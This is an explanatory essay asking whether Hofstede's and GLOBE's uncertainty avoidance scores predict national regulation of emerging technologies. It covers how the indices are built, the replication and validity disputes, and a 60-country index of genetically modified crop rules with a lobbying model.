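# Do national attitudes to uncertainty predict how countries regulate emerging technology?

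## The claim and the survey scores it rests on

Governments often regulate the same new technology very differently. American farmers plant genetically modified seed in most of their maize and soya fields, while farmers in most of the European Union plant none. France draws most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, and Germany shut its last three in April 2023. Laws on embryo research and artificial intelligence (AI) differ too. Some scholars trace these differences to national culture, particularly to *uncertainty avoidance*, which is how threatened members of a society feel by ambiguous or unknown situations.

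Two large surveys make it possible to test the idea by comparing countries' scores for uncertainty avoidance with their laws. The Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede published the first set of scores in 1980, based on questionnaires filled in by IBM staff. An international team called GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness) published a second set in 2004, based on a survey of managers.

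### From unease to law

The claim is a chain with four parts, each supposed to bring about the next:

1. Many people in a country dislike what they do not know and cannot predict.
2. They therefore see more danger in a new technology than people elsewhere see in it.
3. They ask for rules, such as bans, permits, safety tests or labels.
4. Their government supplies the rules, and the country ends up stricter than others.

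Hofstede's theory links a country's attitude to uncertainty with its laws. Vytautas Magnus University's *Cultures And Organizations*, a summary of one of his books, connects feeling threatened by uncertainty with nervous stress and "a need for written and unwritten rules". A teaching page from Andrews University says that countries with high uncertainty avoidance have more laws, and more specific ones, than countries where it is low.

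It is less certain that general unease leads to fear of a particular technology. According to Geert Hofstede's *The 6-D model of national culture*, uncertainty avoidance "has nothing to do with risk avoidance". For example, a motorcyclist on a familiar road accepts a known risk but may still hate ambiguity. If that distinction holds, the scores should matter more for technologies whose dangers nobody can yet estimate than for those whose dangers are large but well understood.

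The claim about regulation also assumes that a high score goes with resistance to a new technology, but Hofstede's theory alone does not settle whether it should go with resistance or enthusiasm. James Madison University's *Hofstede’s Cultural Dimensions* explains that, in his account, societies cope with the anxiety of not knowing through technology, law and religion. People who dislike uncertainty might therefore welcome a drought-resistant crop, which makes the harvest more predictable, or a reactor, which can make a country less dependent on imported fuel.

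When resistance to a new technology succeeds, its most familiar legal form is the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of scientific certainty about a harm is no reason to delay protective measures.

People who say that culture "explains" regulation may mean that a country's score predicts how strict its laws are, or that culture causes the laws to be stricter or looser, so that the same country with a calmer public would have passed looser ones. The scores could predict the laws even if culture did not cause them. Either claim requires a number for the attitude and a number for how strict the law is.

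### How Hofstede built his index

Hofstede ran personnel research at IBM and did not set out to measure culture. The company surveyed its staff about their pay, working conditions, job security and bosses. The surveys he used date from 1967 to 1973 and cover subsidiaries in 72 countries (Hofstede, 2006, *What did GLOBE really measure?*). According to Geert Hofstede's online exhibition, there were 117,000 questionnaires in total, with about 150 questions answered on five-point scales.

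To keep occupation from distorting the comparison, he matched employees from seven occupational groups, two of them managerial, and then averaged the answers by country. He found that secretaries and engineers answered differently, but that countries ranked in the same order whichever group he used. He next looked for questions whose country averages rose and fell together, and each cluster became a "dimension" of culture. The scores therefore describe countries, not individual Danes or Japanese people.

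The Uncertainty Avoidance Index (UAI) combines the answers to three questions:

- **Rules.** Should employees keep to company rules even when they think that breaking one would be in the company's interest? Answers run from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).
- **Staying.** How long do you intend to go on working for this employer? What counts is the percentage who answer less than five years.
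- **Stress.** How often do you feel nervous or tense at work? Answers run from 1 (always) to 5 (never), a scale that survives in Hofstede's 2013 questionnaire, which *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024) reprints.

Golea and Balogh (2015), in *An Analysis of Organisational Culture Dimensions Within the Hospitality Industry*, give the formula that turns these answers into a score:

UAI = 300 − (30 × average rules answer) − (percentage staying under five years) − (40 × average stress answer)

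The formula subtracts the stress score because low numbers on that question mean more stress, so a tense workforce loses fewer points and its index score is higher. The same is true of a workforce that believes in keeping the rules. The constant of 300 mostly brings the results into a convenient range. In principle the index could run from −150 to 230, but real countries fall between 8 (Singapore) and 112 (Greece).

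Two invented countries show how modest differences in answers add up. In the first, the average answer is 2.5 on rules and 3.0 on stress, and 30% of staff plan to leave within five years, so its score is 300 − 75 − 30 − 120 = 75. In the second, the averages are 3.0 and 3.3, and 40% plan to leave, so its score is 300 − 90 − 40 − 132 = 38. The answers differ by half a point on rules, 0.3 points on stress and ten percentage points on plans to leave, but the scores differ by 37 points, about the gap between Germany and Sweden.

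The index's questions about rules and stress refer to an employer's rules and stress at work. No question in the index mentions technology, danger, government or law. Researchers dispute whether the answers reveal an attitude to uncertainty, and *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* found that the dimension did not replicate in survey data from 47 countries.

The table gives the scores of eleven countries that recur in the debate, taken from a list of 30 in Grand Valley State University's *Divergent Cultural Characteristics*. The average score on the full list is 64.5.

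| Country | UAI | EU member |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 8 | no |
| Denmark | 23 | yes |
| Sweden | 29 | yes |
| China | 30 | no |
| United Kingdom | 35 | left in 2020 |
| United States | 46 | no |
| Germany | 65 | yes |
| South Korea | 85 | no |
| France | 86 | yes |
| Japan | 92 | no |
| Portugal | 104 | yes |

If uncertainty avoidance alone determined how strictly countries regulate, Singapore and Denmark would have the loosest rules for every new technology, Japan and Portugal would have the strictest, and Germany would always be stricter than the United States and more lenient than France.

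Some of these scores come with caveats. Germany's 65 is a West German score, since the surveys ended long before reunification. China is not among the 50 countries and three regions that Hofstede ranked from the IBM data, so its 30 was added later. The scores for Portugal and Greece depend on the edition. Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* notes that a 2014 version rescaled outlying values to fit a range of 0 to 100, which cut Portugal from 104 to 99 and Greece from 112 to 100. Hofstede's site compares the maps of his scores to rough "climate maps" and advises readers to look at the worldwide pattern, so small gaps in any edition, such as the single point between South Korea and France, should be given no weight.

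### GLOBE's two scores

The American management scholar Robert House conceived GLOBE in 1991 as a study of leadership. Between 1994 and 1997 some 170 collaborators surveyed about 17,000 managers in 62 societies. The managers worked for 951 local organisations in food processing, financial services and telecommunications. Half answered questions about their society and half about their own organisation.

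Unlike Hofstede, GLOBE asked managers about each dimension twice, once as things are and once as they should be. One item asks how far they agree, on a scale from 1 to 7, that in their society "requirements and instructions are spelled out in detail" so that citizens know what to do. The matching item asks whether requirements and instructions *should* be spelled out in that way. The *GLOBE practices score* combines four items of the first type and measures how orderly and rule-bound managers say their society is. The *GLOBE values score* combines five items of the second type and measures how orderly and rule-bound they think it should be. GLOBE reverses the answers so that a high score means more order, then averages them.

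The two scores and the UAI measure different points in the chain. The UAI, which includes a question about stress, is closest to the unease at the start. The values score almost directly measures demand for rules, since one of its items asks whether society should have rules or laws for almost all situations. The practices score sits near the end because the matching item asks whether society already has them. A researcher who uses the practices score to predict strict regulation risks predicting regulation from reports of existing regulation. A strong result would show that managers in heavily regulated countries notice the regulation, but it would reveal little about culture.

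Both projects also scored attitudes to the future. *Long-term orientation* is Hofstede's country score for valuing future rewards, thrift and adaptation over tradition and quick results. It came from a 23-country study led by the psychologist Michael Harris Bond, not from the IBM surveys. Bond's study used a questionnaire first written in Chinese, and Hofstede added the dimension to his model in 1991. He later replaced those scores with ones Michael Minkov calculated from the World Values Survey, a long-running poll of the general public, so two studies that cite "Hofstede's long-term orientation" may use different data. GLOBE's counterpart, *future orientation*, again has a practices and a values version. GLOBE asked respondents, for example, whether people succeed by planning ahead or by taking life as it comes. In this debate, researchers use these scores mainly to study how well governments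 prepare for AI.

### What counts as strict

The other side of the comparison is *regulatory strictness*, meaning how much a country's binding rules forbid, delay or burden the use of a technology. A ban on planting a crop forbids its use, a moratorium or a licence that takes years to get delays it, and duties to label, test, document or insure burden it. Voluntary codes and national strategies do not count, because nobody has to obey them.

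Hofstede's theory mostly concerns how much law a country has, rather than how strict that law is. A country can ban a technology in one sentence of a statute, or write a two-hundred-page code to let companies use it. A study that counts laws can therefore find what Hofstede would expect and reveal little about how freely anyone may use the technology. According to Geert Hofstede's exhibition, societies high in uncertainty avoidance may also create many rules that people do not necessarily keep. If so, a strictness score compiled from statute books will make those countries look stricter than they are in practice.

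### Correlation and its limits

When each country has a score on two measures, researchers usually compare the measures with a *correlation*, written *r*, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely they move together. At 1 the plotted points lie exactly on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line relationship.

Suppose five countries have UAI scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and a researcher rates the strictness of their laws at 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5. To calculate *r*, the researcher first subtracts each measure's average from its numbers. The UAI scores become −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40, and the strictness ratings become −1, −2, 1, 0 and 2. Multiplying each country's pair of new numbers and adding the results gives 160. Squaring the new numbers and adding them up gives 4,000 for the UAI scores and 10 for the ratings. The square root of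 4,000 times 10 is 200, so *r* is 160 divided by 200, or 0.8.

The square of *r*, here 0.64, is the *share of variation* that the two measures have in common. A straight line through the five points would account for 64% of the variation in strictness. The share falls much faster than *r*. Had the marks been 3, 1, 4, 5 and 2, *r* would be 0.2 and the share only 4%. For the actual surveys, Hofstede's 2006 article cites a correlation of 0.35 between the UAI and GLOBE's values score, a share of about 12%, and one of −0.62 between the UAI and GLOBE's practices score.

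Five countries is a very small sample. The marks 1 to 5 can be assigned to them in 120 ways, and eight of those give an *r* of 0.8 or higher, so chance alone would produce such a result about one time in fifteen. The sample is effectively even smaller because Denmark and Sweden are alike in so many ways that they amount to less than two separate tests.

Even if the chain from unease to law is real, the correlation between them could be weak. Suppose each of the three steps (from unease to perceived danger, from danger to demand for rules, and from demand to law) has a correlation of 0.5, which is respectable for social science. If unease affects the law by no other route and the relationships are roughly linear, the correlation between unease and law is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.13. Unease would then account for less than 2% of the variation in law, making culture a minor influence. With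 a correlation of 0.8 at every step, the overall correlation would be about 0.51, and the share would be 26%. A very strong correlation would suggest that something besides the chain connects the survey scores with the laws.

A third factor, such as wealth or religion, might shape both attitudes and laws. Hofstede argued that differences economic factors can account for need no cultural explanation, and he often analysed rich and poor countries separately for that reason. Causation could also run from regulation to the survey score. Where labour law makes dismissal difficult, staff may plan to stay longer with their employer, and that alone raises the country's UAI.

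### The two rival explanations

*Institutions* are the formal rules of politics, such as electoral systems, courts, federalism and EU membership, that determine who can pass or block a law. On this account, two equally anxious publics can end up with different regulation. Under proportional representation, a green party with 8% of the vote can enter parliament and bargain its way into a coalition. With single-member districts, the same share may win hardly any seats. Institutions can also give different publics the same regulation. An EU regulation binds Denmark, with a UAI of 23, and Portugal, with 104, identically. Where the EU sets the rules, this 81-point difference in uncertainty avoidance should have little effect on the law. Defenders of the cultural account can answer that culture shaped the institutions. Testing this requires cases in which institutions changed while culture stayed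 the same.

*Interest groups* are organised farmers, firms, consumers, churches or campaigners who press governments for rules that suit them. This explanation assumes that people organise when they have enough at stake. A seed company or a reactor builder stands to gain a great deal from permissive law, and organic growers or a church opposed to embryo research will work hard for a restrictive one, while most citizens have too little at stake to get involved. If competition between these groups decides regulation, a country can be strict about crops and relaxed about reactors, depending on who is strong in each field, and it can change course when the balance shifts. The UAI alone cannot explain either pattern, because France's score is 86 for both maize and nuclear power, and the surveys behind it ended in 1973.

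## Whether the scores measure attitudes to uncertainty

Hofstede and GLOBE did not measure the same attitude, because their scores rank countries differently. The correlation between Hofstede's Uncertainty Avoidance Index (UAI) and the GLOBE practices score is −0.62, so the countries where IBM staff were tense and attached to rules tend to be the ones whose managers describe a disorderly society. The GLOBE values score rises with the UAI, but the correlation is only 0.35. Hofstede also gives a correlation of −0.62 between GLOBE's two scores, so the more order managers report, the less they tend to want.

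### How a finding can change sign

The table compares the UAI and the practices score for eight countries. The UAI figures for Switzerland, Turkey and Russia come from *Uncertainty avoidance* (2022), a chapter of the online book *Motivation and Emotion*. The exact GLOBE figures come from *Descriptive Statistics of GLOBE Cultural Practices*, an appendix in London Metropolitan University's repository. The descriptions in words come from GLOBE's *Nordic Europe* and a blog post, *Uncertainty Avoidance* (2014). The average practices score across 61 societies is 4.16 out of 7, according to the blog post.

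| Country | UAI | GLOBE practices score |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 23 | very high |
| Sweden | 29 | very high |
| United Kingdom | 35 | 4.65 (England) |
| United States | 46 | 4.15 |
| Switzerland | 58 | highest of all (German-speaking part) |
| Turkey | 85 | 3.63 |
| Russia | 95 | lowest of all |
| Greece | 112 | low |

Suppose British, American and Turkish laws on some technology were rated 1, 2 and 3 for strictness. Those ratings would correlate with the UAI at 0.95 and with the practices score at almost exactly −1. A researcher using the UAI would conclude that countries high in uncertainty avoidance regulate more strictly, while one using the practices score would conclude the opposite from the same three laws.

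Sunil Venaik and Paul Brewer, two UQ Business School academics who compared the Hofstede and GLOBE projects, pointed to a similar conflict in research on corruption, according to the school's 2010 account of their work. One researcher used Hofstede's scores and found that the most corrupt countries were the highest in uncertainty avoidance, while another project used GLOBE's scores and concluded the opposite.

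Sometimes an effect appears with one score but not the other. Alipour (2019), in *The conceptual difference really matters*, examined firms in 44 countries between 1990 and 2017. A higher UAI reduced firms' risk-taking, but a higher practices score did not. Researchers who want to predict regulation therefore need to choose a score, and justify the choice, before looking at the laws. Otherwise, they could try both scores and publish only the result that supports the conclusion they prefer.

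### Whether managers described their countries or their ideals

Hofstede blamed the conflict on GLOBE's questions. Managers can say how orderly their society is only if they know how orderly other societies are, and he thought it naive to expect that knowledge of mostly first-line managers in local firms. Without it, he argued, they judged their country against their ideals. A manager who wanted clearer rules would report that the rules were unclear, so the two GLOBE scores would move in opposite directions.

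He found the same negative correlation between practices and values on most of GLOBE's other dimensions, making seven of the nine in all. The two exceptions were equality between men and women and loyalty within families and other close groups. He thought these were the easiest subjects to answer about because everybody knows them at first hand.

Hofstede also distinguished what people want for themselves (*the desired*) from what they think people in general ought to want (*the desirable*). Most of the IBM questions concerned the desired, while GLOBE's values questions concern the desirable. An engineer, for example, may feel uneasy about breaking a company rule and still believe that society has too many rules.

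GLOBE's researchers replied in the same journal that they saw no theoretical or empirical basis for the complaint that their values questions were too abstract. They also called Hofstede's re-analysis of their data inappropriate.

The managers may have described their countries accurately. People who live with plenty of order may want a little less of it, and people who cannot tell what officials expect may want more. GLOBE's regional profiles fit this explanation. Managers in Denmark, Finland and Sweden reported a great deal of order and wanted less, and according to GLOBE's *Germanic Europe*, the German-speaking countries wanted less order than any other group.

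Hofstede's re-analysis also contains some evidence that the answers reflect real differences in order between countries. He applied factor analysis, which groups scores that rise and fall together, to GLOBE's results for 56 countries. The practices and values scores for uncertainty avoidance were at opposite ends of a single factor, which correlated at 0.75 with national income per head. Real differences in order would produce such a correlation, because rich countries can usually afford administrations that publish their rules and apply them. It is less obvious why the answers would follow income so closely if managers had merely projected their ideals.

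This makes it harder to explain regulation with the practices score. Strict rules need agencies, laboratories and inspectors, so rich countries could have both high practices scores and elaborate technology law without any common cultural cause. Hofstede left France, Morocco, Qatar and Taiwan out of the re-analysis because GLOBE's tables listed all four as frequent outliers, which suggested systematic errors. GLOBE's numbers are therefore a poor basis for explaining French policy on reactors or crops.

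A high UAI and a low practices score can both be accurate for the same country. Greece, for example, could have many laws and still leave its citizens unsure what to do. Hofstede found that people in high-UAI countries want government to make decisions for them but distrust it. They might therefore prefer a ban to a licensing system, because a ban requires less trust in officials, but neither survey covered that choice.

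### Stress and attachment to rules

Venaik and Brewer proposed that the two projects had measured different things under the same name. In their view, uncertainty avoidance has a stress component and a rule component. The UAI mostly measures stress, while both GLOBE scores concern rules, so the GLOBE scores need not match the UAI.

Hofstede's formula fits this account because it gives the stress answer more weight than the rules answer. A finding by Hofstede and the personality psychologist Robert McCrae also fits it. Across 33 countries, the UAI accounted for 31% of the variation in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and low.

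The reason for putting stress and rules in one index is less clear. Hofstede combined his three questions because countries' average answers to them were correlated, but individual employees' answers were not. Employees who felt more stress were less likely to plan on staying with IBM, although both stress and plans to stay raise a country's UAI. He interpreted these as alternative reactions to the same pressure, so in an anxious country some people would hold on to their jobs and others would feel tense.

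The split matters for regulation because stress and a preference for rules could have different effects on how people see a technology. The most useful recent test is *Cultural uncertainty avoidance predicts consumers’ affective reactions to chemicals* (Martin, 2025), which used a 2019 survey of 27,042 people in 28 European countries. Respondents rated how worried they were about the effects of chemicals in everyday products on their health and on the environment. On a scale from 1 to 4, country averages ranged from 3.07 in Finland to 3.81 in Cyprus, with Greece second highest at 3.60.

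After adjusting for respondents' age, sex, education and money troubles, Martin found that the GLOBE values score accounted for 54% of the variation between 17 countries. The UAI accounted for 26% of the variation between 27. When Martin put both scores into one model for the same 17 countries, only GLOBE's remained statistically significant. Martin concluded that attachment to rules, rather than anxiety, explains the worry. The result may be partly explained by a GLOBE item about order and consistency "even at the expense of experimentation and innovation", the closest item in either survey to a question about new technology.

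The effect is moderate. A country one point higher on GLOBE's seven-point scale scored about 0.2 points higher on worry. The effect is also hard to separate from wealth, because managers in Europe's poorer countries tended to want more rules. The values score and national income correlated at −0.84 in Martin's data. The values score still significantly predicted worry when Martin controlled for income.

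Martin also tried to rule out hidden causes with *instrumental variables*, which are measures that are related to uncertainty avoidance but can affect worry only through it. The instruments were three other GLOBE practices scores, for planning ahead, inequality of power and loyalty within close groups. Hofstede had found the planning and loyalty scores to be among the GLOBE scores most closely tied to national wealth. Wealth can affect worry in other ways, so the instruments probably do too. Martin's statistical checks found no such problem, but with 17 countries they could easily have missed one.

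Martin's other results lend some support to the rival explanations. People worried less in countries where more of the public trusted the authorities to protect consumers, and in countries where the chemical industry made up more of the economy. Industry size alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in worry between 25 countries. When Martin put industry size and the GLOBE score in the same model and dropped two unusually influential countries, 12 countries were left and neither factor was significant.

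The study supports the second link in the cultural chain, from a general attitude to seeing danger in a particular thing, but two more links separate worry about chemicals from a law. It also suggests that researchers predicting demand for regulation should try the GLOBE values score before the UAI.

### Attempts to find the dimension again

Hofstede's scores came from surveys of one company's staff about 50 years ago, so it matters whether other people's answers produce the same pattern. Michael Minkov, a Bulgarian researcher who worked with Hofstede, has reached opposite conclusions on this question.

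*A replication of Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance dimension across nationally representative samples* (2014) used answers from the 2010 European Social Survey, which covered the general public in 25 European countries and Israel, to build a new uncertainty avoidance score. The new score correlated with Hofstede's at 0.81 across 17 countries, so the two scores share about 66% of their variation. That is a close match for surveys some forty years apart, and it suggests that the differences between European countries had not faded much.

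Three years later Minkov (2017), in *A revision of Hofstede’s model of national culture*, reached the opposite conclusion using a survey of nearly 53,000 randomly selected people in 56 countries. The dimension lacked internal reliability, meaning that answers to the questions supposed to reflect it did not vary together across countries. Approval of restrictive rules and laws was associated with collectivism, the priority of the group over the individual, but not with national anxiety. The UAI also failed to predict its supposed main correlates, including economic freedom. The Hofstede Center, part of a consultancy, helped to organise the survey, so the finding cannot be attributed to a hostile sponsor.

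The new survey asked about life in general, whereas Hofstede had asked about work, so defenders of the index could still dispute the result. In *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, Minkov and his colleague Kaasa therefore used questions about work goals and stress at work that resembled the IBM ones. Uncertainty avoidance again failed to appear as a dimension, and the questions meant to measure it were not associated with Hofstede's country scores. Individualism and a revised form of long-term orientation did appear in the same data, so a flaw in the survey is an unlikely explanation. Minkov and Kaasa concluded that uncertainty avoidance is an artefact of the IBM data, with no counterpart outside the company.

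The European success and the worldwide failures are compatible. Northern and southern Europe differ in income, religion, trust and much else, and these differences tend to occur together. Stress and approval of rules might follow the same north-south divide, and so correlate within Europe but not once Asia, Africa and the Americas are included. Martin's data fit this explanation, since the UAI and the GLOBE values score correlate at 0.65 among the European countries, nearly double the correlation in GLOBE's wider sample.

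The evidence for the UAI is strongest within Europe, where EU law leaves member states the least freedom to regulate differently. It is much weaker for comparisons between Europe and the United States or East Asia, where laws differ most and where people most often explain the differences by culture. A correlation across fifty countries on several continents might be real, but it would be risky to call it an effect of uncertainty avoidance, because it could come from collectivism, wealth or stress.

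### Whether an answer means the same in every country

Even when a dimension appears in every survey, comparisons between countries can be misleading if people in those countries understand or answer the questions differently. Researchers check for this with a three-stage test of *measurement invariance*.

Countries' average scores can be compared safely only if the questions pass three tests. The first is whether the same questions belong together in each country. If answers about rules and stress are correlated in Germany but not in France, the two countries have no common attitude to compare. The second is whether each question is equally closely related to the attitude in both countries. The third is whether people with the same attitude give the same answer. A French employee and a German employee might be equally calm, yet the French one might more readily tick "often nervous" because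 of the translation or because complaining about work is more acceptable in France. France would then get a higher score without having a more anxious workforce.

Schmitz and Weber applied such a test to uncertainty avoidance in *Are Hofstede's dimensions valid?* (2014), using data they had collected in France and Germany in 2011. They concluded that the construct was not valid. France scores well above Germany on the UAI, and the two countries differ sharply over nuclear power, so supporters of the cultural explanation might use this comparison as evidence.

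A serious defence of the index is that Hofstede never claimed his dimensions describe individuals, whereas an invariance test examines how individuals' answers fit together within each country. *The ecological fallacy in national culture research* (Brewer and Venaik, 2014) quotes Minkov and Hofstede as calling the dimensions "meaningless as descriptors of individuals". On that view, the index was bound to fail the test, and the failure does not undermine comparisons between whole countries.

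The cultural explanation of regulation starts with people who feel uneasy, see danger and ask for rules. If the UAI describes only countries and not people, as its defenders say, it cannot show that high-scoring countries have more people of this sort, and someone would have to explain how a nation can be uneasy in a way its citizens are not. This defence also doesn't address translation and answering habits, which distort a country's average as much as an individual's answer. Martin acknowledges the same doubt about the chemicals survey, but replies that the differences between countries follow other national traits too regularly to be an accident of measurement. That regularity is evidence against random error, but weaker evidence against an answering habit shared by a whole region.

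Schramm‐Nielsen (2000), in *How to interpret uncertainty avoidance scores*, compared Danish and French firms and concluded that a low UAI score does not necessarily mean that people have little need for certainty. Denmark's score of 23 is therefore weak evidence that Danes would tolerate a technology whose effects nobody understands.

### Avoiding uncertainty and avoiding risk

A risk is a known danger whose likelihood is also known, at least roughly. Uncertainty means that people cannot say what might happen, or how likely it is. Hofstede gives fast driving as an example of a risk that is dangerous but not ambiguous. A country can therefore score high on uncertainty avoidance and still have fast, dangerous roads.

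GLOBE's version of the concept also differs from simple caution. Cornelius Grove (2005), summarizing the project, writes that societies high in uncertainty avoidance take "moderate, carefully calculated risks", while societies low in it calculate less. A high-scoring country might accept a dangerous technology once engineers had estimated the danger and officials had written procedures for it.

Evidence that the index separates attitudes to uncertainty from attitudes to risk is mixed. Alipour's finding that firms take fewer risks in high-UAI countries is hard to reconcile with Hofstede's statement that the index has nothing to do with avoiding risk. However, managers rarely know the odds of a business decision, so what counts as risk-taking in company accounts may include considerable uncertainty. Chemicals also involve both risk and uncertainty. Some have well-measured effects, but Martin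 notes that even experts often remain unsure how dangerous a substance is.

The distinction makes the cultural account testable. Governments know far more about a technology's dangers after decades of use than after a few years, even if the dangers have not changed. If high-scoring countries regulate strictly because they dislike uncertainty, their laws should be unusually strict when a technology is new and move closer to other countries' laws as experience builds up. If their laws stay just as strict once the dangers are well understood, something other than dislike of uncertainty is keeping them in place.

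## Genetically modified crops: national rules in sixty countries compared

Genetically modified (GM) crops should be a good test of the cultural explanation, because governments had to write rules for food that hardly anyone had grown or eaten before. Scientists make these crops by altering a plant's DNA, often by adding a gene from another species. The American company Calgene sold the first one, a tomato with a longer shelf life, in 1994, and large-scale planting began in 1996 with a soya bean that survives weedkiller. If dislike of uncertainty leads to strict regulation, countries where it is stronger should have passed stricter laws in those early years.

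Vigani and Olper (2012), in *GMO Standards, Endogenous Policy and the Market for Information*, scored 60 countries' rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), using information gathered up to June 2008. They wanted to know which economic and political conditions go with strict rules. They did not test culture, but anyone can compare their index with the uncertainty scores.

### How the index measures strictness

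The index covers six kinds of rule and gives stricter rules more points. The table shows the maximum score for a country that allows GM products and the score for one that has declared itself GM-free, meaning that nobody may grow or sell them there.

| Category | Strictest rules short of a ban | Points | GM-free country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | mandatory, under the precautionary principle | 3 | 4 |
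| Risk assessment | mandatory | 2 | 3 |
| Labelling | mandatory, with a threshold of 1% GM content or less | 3 | 4 |
| Traceability | mandatory records along the food chain | 2 | 3 |
| Coexistence | exhaustive guidelines for keeping GM and other crops apart | 3 | 4 |
| International agreements | membership of both | 2 | up to 2 |
| Total | | 15 | up to 20 |

Traceability means sellers keep records of where a product came from, so authorities can withdraw it if something goes wrong. Coexistence rules include minimum distances between fields, barriers against pollen and compensation for farmers whose crops pick up GM traces. The two agreements are the Codex Alimentarius, which sets international food standards, and the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governs the movement of living modified organisms across borders.

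Looser rules earn fewer points. For example, a country gets two points for approval instead of three if it follows *substantial equivalence*, the American principle that a GM product essentially the same as its conventional counterpart needs no special treatment. Voluntary labelling earns one point. Vigani and Olper added up the points without weighting them and converted the total to a scale from 0 to 1, so each point is worth 0.05.

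Hong Kong has the lowest score, 0.10, for a proposed risk assessment and a voluntary labelling scheme. The United States scores 0.35, the EU averages 0.69 and Japan scores 0.70. Zambia and Zimbabwe, the only GM-free countries in the sample, score 1.00. Large food exporters tend to score low, with Canada at 0.30 and Argentina at 0.40.

Every EU member in the index scores between 0.60 and 0.75, and the differences between them probably reflect little besides coexistence rules. Common EU law covered approval, risk assessment, labelling and traceability. The highest marks short of a ban in these areas, plus two points for the agreements, come to 12 points, or 0.60. Member states wrote their own coexistence rules, which could add up to three points, for a maximum of 0.75.

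The scoring is also least reliable for coexistence. Vigani and Olper point out that a government could keep GM crops out of its fields by failing to issue coexistence rules, because farmers could not plant the crops without those rules. That government would lose points for being obstructive. By 2010 six EU countries grew GM maize, and their average score was 0.67, almost the same as the EU average. Portugal, which grew it, and Italy, which had in effect banned it, both scored 0.75.

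The index measures written law, and enforcement can be stricter or looser. Mexico and Vietnam required labels but set no threshold for GM content. Inspectors unsure what counts as a trace might reject every shipment that contains any, so a rule that looks lenient as written could be strict in practice. Vigani and Olper expected the index to overstate strictness in rich countries, because those countries' rules are detailed and well documented. They also warned that some developing countries were slow to enforce the laws they had passed.

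### The lobbying model

To choose which conditions to test, Vigani and Olper drew on a model by the economists Swinnen and Vandemoortele in which a government sets a food standard under pressure from two organised groups, producers and consumers. Domestic welfare, W, is the sum of producers' profits and consumers' surplus, the amount by which consumers value their purchases above the price they pay:

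W = producers' profits + consumers' surplus

The government cares about welfare, but it also wants political contributions. It chooses the standard that makes this total as large as possible:

(αp × producers' contributions) + (αc × consumers' contributions) + W

The weights αp and αc represent how effectively each group lobbies. Each group contributes according to what it would gain or lose from the standard.

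Suppose a stricter labelling rule would cost producers 10 million euros and be worth 8 million to consumers. It would reduce welfare by 2 million, so a government that ignored lobbying would reject it. If only consumers lobby, with a weight of 0.5, their support is worth 4 million to the government, which outweighs the lost welfare, and the rule passes. If producers also lobby with the same weight, their opposition counts for 5 million. The total is then 4 − 5 − 2, or −3 million, and the government rejects the rule.

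Trade changes what producers and consumers have at stake. A country that imports most of its maize has few maize growers to object to a strict standard, and if it grows none, only consumers lobby. However, producers who can comply more cheaply than foreign competitors may support a strict standard because it protects them from imports.

In the lobbying model, uncertainty avoidance could affect regulation through consumers, because people who feel more threatened by unfamiliar food would value a strict standard more and lobby harder for it. A later version added the effect of news coverage on how dangerous consumers think a product is. The model allows for a cultural influence, but it also implies that equally anxious publics would get different laws if one country exported maize and the other imported it.

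### What went with strict rules

Vigani and Olper had complete data for 55 of the 60 countries and used a regression, which estimates how the index changes with one condition while holding the others constant. The table converts their main estimates into changes of a realistic size. Where it gives a range, the estimate depends on whether the model allows for differences between world regions.

| Difference between two otherwise similar countries | Difference in GM index |
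|---|---|
| share of exports that is food sold to the EU and Japan: 10 percentage points higher | +0.03 |
| share of land planted with GM crops: 10 points higher | −0.07 to −0.08 |
| share of farmland that is organic: 5 points higher | +0.08 to +0.10 |
| environmental regulation: one point higher on a four-point scale | +0.11 to +0.13 |
| influence of political donations: one point higher on a seven-point scale | about +0.05 |
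| democracy: one point higher on a 20-point scale | less than +0.01, not significant |

The export result held without the EU countries, which trade heavily with one another. Exporters had good reason to match the rules of strict markets. In 2005, after finding traces of an unauthorised GM maize, the EU demanded certificates for American maize shipments. The pressure can also come from companies. *GM-free private standards and their effects on biosafety decision-making in developing countries* documents 29 cases in 21 countries in which private importers affected policy decisions, mostly because officials feared losing exports. Many of those officials wrongly believed that Europe or Japan was their only possible market, or that keeping GM and other crops separate would always be too expensive. Uncertainty about customers made these governments cautious, and the survey scores do not measure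 that kind of uncertainty.

A larger share of privately owned newspapers and television was associated with stricter rules in countries with incomes above about $6,600 a head, and with looser rules in poorer countries. Vigani and Olper suggest that commercial media in rich countries use alarming stories about food to attract audiences, while in poor countries farmers make up much of the audience. This remains a conjecture, because their data cover media ownership but not what the media reported.

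The lobbying result also gives little evidence about who did the lobbying, because it comes from a survey of business executives on how much legal donations to parties influence policy in general. Vigani and Olper infer that in Europe the effective lobbies were environmental groups and organic growers. Countries with more organic land had stricter rules, particularly on labelling and coexistence, which is consistent with that inference because organic growers lose sales if GM pollen reaches their fields.

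Democracy made no measurable difference, but the sample was poorly suited to finding one. The average country scored 17.5 on a democracy scale from 0 to 20, so there were few autocracies for comparison.

The model accounts for 71% of the variation in the index, or 74% with the regional differences included. Without the media variables, the 74% falls to 59%. These figures somewhat overstate the model's fit, because it has 13 explanatory variables for 55 countries. Thirteen variables unrelated to GM policy would on average account for 24% of the variation by chance. The standard correction lowers the 71% to about 62%, which is still high for a comparison between countries.

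Some of the causation may also run the other way. Farmers plant GM crops where the law lets them, so a large GM area could be a result of lenient rules rather than a cause of them. Vigani and Olper tried to isolate the effect of planting on law by using the area under sorghum, dry peas, sunflowers and flax, which are substitutes for the main GM crops but had no widely grown GM varieties. The estimated effect of planting became larger but less precise, and the lobbying effect was no longer significant.

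A second regression, with a different measure of strictness, points to some of the same causes. In *Political and Economic Determinants of Asynchronous Approval of New GM Events*, Rosa and colleagues (2018) studied how far countries lagged behind one another in approving the same GM plants between 2000 and 2015. Corruption, the size of the rural population and trade with strict markets were all linked to the length of the lag. Lags were shorter in countries with efficient regulators and more internet users. Rosa and colleagues suggest that people who get their news online see less of the traditional media's negative coverage of GM food.

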